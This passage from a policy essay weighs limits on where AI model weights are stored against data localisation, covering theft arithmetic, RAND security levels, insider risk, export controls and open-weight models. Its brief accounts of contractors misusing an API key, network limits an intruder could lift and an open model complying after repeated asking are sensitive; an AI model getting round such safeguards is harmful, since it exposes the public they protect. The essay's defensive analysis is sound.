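Storing a patient register in Frankfurt achieves little if an engineer abroad can read it. Limiting where model weights are kept achieves more, because it stops people who need their own copy, for instance to remove the safeguards or to keep the model running after its developer has shut it down. It does not stop customers with API access, who for some harms need only an answer from the model. Just Security makes this point about technical information on weapons, which a model could give to an anonymous user abroad whatever the limits on its weights.

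A developer can obey the strictest rule on where weights are stored and still have people use its models without permission, as an incident at Anthropic shows. In spring 2026 the company learned that a few contractors at firms that label its data had exploited a flaw to get an API key. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks but that nobody took any weights.

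Controls on weights have one advantage over data localisation, which is that large models need many advanced chips to run. A thief can read a stolen patient register on a laptop, but just loading a trillion weights at two bytes each would fill the memory of 25 H100s. An adversary without the weights would have to train its own model, which the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated would take thousands of advanced chips and several months or more. Controls on chips therefore make controls on weights more effective.

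Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects that developers increasingly improve their models through better methods and not just more computing power. It gives the example of DeepSeek, which has built highly competitive models despite export controls. More efficient methods weaken both barriers because they reduce the number of chips needed to train a rival model or run a stolen one. But Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, so chips still seem to matter a good deal.

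The location of a training corpus matters mainly before training. Once a developer has trained on the data, it can delete its copy and keep most of the benefit. Weights need protection for as long as anyone would want to run them.

### Can anyone repair a breach?

A leak of personal data is harder to undo than a missing local copy, which is easy to supply. Some of the harm from a leak can be repaired, as when a bank replaces a stolen card, but a hospital can't change a patient's medical history. Each record mostly affects one person, so a thief who steals 1% of a register harms far fewer people than one who steals all of it.

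A thief with one complete copy of a model's weights has all of the model's capabilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security worried that a terrorist organisation might gain permanent access to an advanced model in this way, and it saw some risk even when a trusted company in an allied country held the weights. This is the pessimists' best point, because a localisation law can still do some good after many small breaches, while a limit on weights may fail completely after one.

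Purpose-built training data is in between. A rival that steals part of it gets only part of the benefit. But once the rival has trained a model on the data, it has little reason to undo that training, and the owner may never find out.

### Illustration: copying a model in 27 minutes

Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, and a thief can use the whole of a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second:

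10^12 weights × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^12 bytes, or 2 terabytes

(2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

A real transfer would take somewhat longer because of other traffic. Anthropic responded quickly, shutting down the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but three complete copies of this model could have been transferred out in the same time.

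Limiting outgoing traffic to 100 megabits a second would stretch the theft to about 44 hours, so the developer might be able to stop it partway. Once the theft is complete, it probably can't be undone. Attacksurfaceai reports that Anthropic has such limits but enforces them through its network, so an intruder who took control of the network might be able to lift them. Security researchers recommend a stricter standard for defending against capable governments, which would build the limits into the hardware.

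A stolen model loses value as newer models overtake it, some of them free to download, whereas personal data such as a patient's diagnosis may stay sensitive for life. If an equally capable open-weight model appears six months after the theft, the thief has had six months' advantage. Those months can still matter a great deal if the model is good at breaking into computers and defenders were counting on that time to fix their systems.

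### Does the law reach those it binds?

Here the optimists have a better case for weights than for personal data, because very few companies train frontier models, while every clinic and online shop has personal data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. The paper lists the security of model weights among the elements these policies share.

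These developers mostly want what the law would require. A social network may save money by moving personal data abroad, while a developer that loses control of its weights may lose its main product. Some models are not offered outside the company even as a service. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had no current plans to release a stronger internal model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

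Developers also obey quickly. Anthropic carried out the June order on Fable and Mythos within hours. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the government's reversal showed how hard such a restriction is to sustain when comparable abilities are available elsewhere. If so, the order was hard to keep in place because of other companies' models, not because Anthropic disobeyed.

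A law on weights could work by requiring developers to protect them, even if, as pessimists can point out, the people it has to stop are foreign spies with no customers or licences to lose. A law that requires banks to have vaults doesn't need to reach the robbers either. The success of a law on weights would depend on how good the protection is.

Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five levels of security for model weights. Their report considers 38 distinct kinds of attack and attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced governments, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose head co-wrote the report. One commentator, Attacksurfaceai, judged in 2026 that frontier companies were at about level 3, though outsiders can't see most of what the companies do. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders but not governments.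 Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the leading state hackers, and level 5 might stop most of their highest-priority ones.

Insiders are a particular difficulty. The newsletter ailabwatch criticised Anthropic for an earlier security standard that did not cover some of them. It argued that many outsiders can hack an insider, so a company vulnerable to its own staff is also vulnerable to many outsiders. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's newer policy covers insiders and recommends security level 4 for the industry. Companies still have to reach that level, and it isn't the highest one.

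A developer's interest in secrecy also doesn't fully match the public's. If someone uses a stolen model to attack hospitals, the developer loses some sales, but the hospitals and their patients bear most of the damage. Without outside pressure, a developer will probably spend less on security than the public would want. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for regulation, would count the theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, alongside events that cause actual harm.

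Training-data vendors are also few and easy to reach, but they make money by selling to as many laboratories as they can. A ban on sales abroad would work against their interests, so a government would have to watch them more closely than it watches developers. Public web text has hardly any such suppliers to watch, so a government would have to control everyone who can open the page.

### Illustration: leaks from 5 sites and from 20

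If each site has an independent 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among *n* sites is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 4.9% for 5 sites and 18.2% for 20. If the model is worth stealing for only six months, the chances of a leak in that period are about 2.5% and 9.6%. The 1% is invented, and nobody outside the developers has the information to estimate the real figure.

Some proposals would increase the number of sites that hold model weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that an American-led group of allies could develop frontier models together. If security were good enough, the group might send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, which could adapt the model and offer it locally. This would meet some of the allies' objections to depending on servers in the United States, but each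 new member would add at least one more site from which the weights could be stolen.

The risks at different sites may not be independent, because sites often share software, suppliers and administrators, and one flaw may open all of them. In the extreme case, where a flaw opens either every site or none, the chance of a leak stays at 1% however many sites there are. If half of each site's 1% risk comes from a shared cause and half from the site itself, the chance is about 3% for 5 sites and 10% for 20. Extra sites therefore add less risk than they would if the risks were independent, but closing sites doesn't remove the shared part.

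Shared causes are plausible because security failures at one company tend to come in clusters. Attacksurfaceai lists several at Anthropic in March and April 2026. People used Mythos Preview without authorisation through a contractor, a badly configured website revealed information about the model early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool. None involved stolen weights, but they suggest weaknesses in the company's general security practice that moving a data centre to another country wouldn't fix.

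Sites also differ in how secure they are, and a thief will look for the weakest. Suppose 19 sites each have a 0.1% yearly chance of a leak and one careless site has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 11.7%. Closing ten of the good sites would reduce it only to 10.8%, but closing the careless one would reduce it to 1.9%. A list of approved countries is a crude way to find the careless site, because it might well be in an approved country.

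### Open weights and successor models

Limits on where weights are kept don't help once a model's developer has published them. The AI reporter Tony Peng, quoted in Tech Policy Press, says, "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." On this view, banning such a model would stop only honest users. Tech Policy Press compares this argument to the gun lobby's line that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. It argues that safety reviews are ineffective unless governments can restrict the models that fail them.

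A ban would have some effect on companies that run open models for others. Bresnick reports that at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. A government could order those in its territory to stop, and many customers would give up on the model or pay more to run it themselves. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. However, removing a model from Amazon's servers would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

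American law also has little power over the publishers. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and some open models are small enough to run on a personal device. According to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), the Chinese government hasn't decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for both open source and AI that stays secure and controllable. The supply of strong open models therefore depends more on the Chinese government than on the US government.

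How much this undermines a limit on closed weights depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, compared open and closed models on hacking. On short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

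The open models were also cheaper. One run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which completed less of the attack. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but it complied after they asked again a few times.

The gap may not keep shrinking. The institute cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the institute and its American counterpart, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models. Confining a closed model's weights is worth more when the gap is wide, because confinement gains four months at most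 if an open model will do the same things in four months.

Strict controls can also make open models more popular. After the June order on Fable and Mythos, the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers to use open weights so that they would control their own fate. However, open weights may not give customers full control. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give the weights away to sell the technology around them, which makes customers dependent in a different way.

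Model weights differ from patient records because a rival can produce an open-weight substitute for them. A company in Shenzhen can train a model as good as last year's best American one, perhaps with the help of distillation or ideas from other laboratories, but it can't recreate a Frankfurt hospital's patient register. RAND finds that algorithmic insights, the discoveries that make training work better, are harder to protect than weights because they are spread more widely through an organisation. An engineer who changes jobs can remember how a training method works but can't memorise a trillion numbers. Even if every copy of today's best model stayed in Virginia, the government would have to restrict its successor too, and that might come from a company that had never had a copy of the original.
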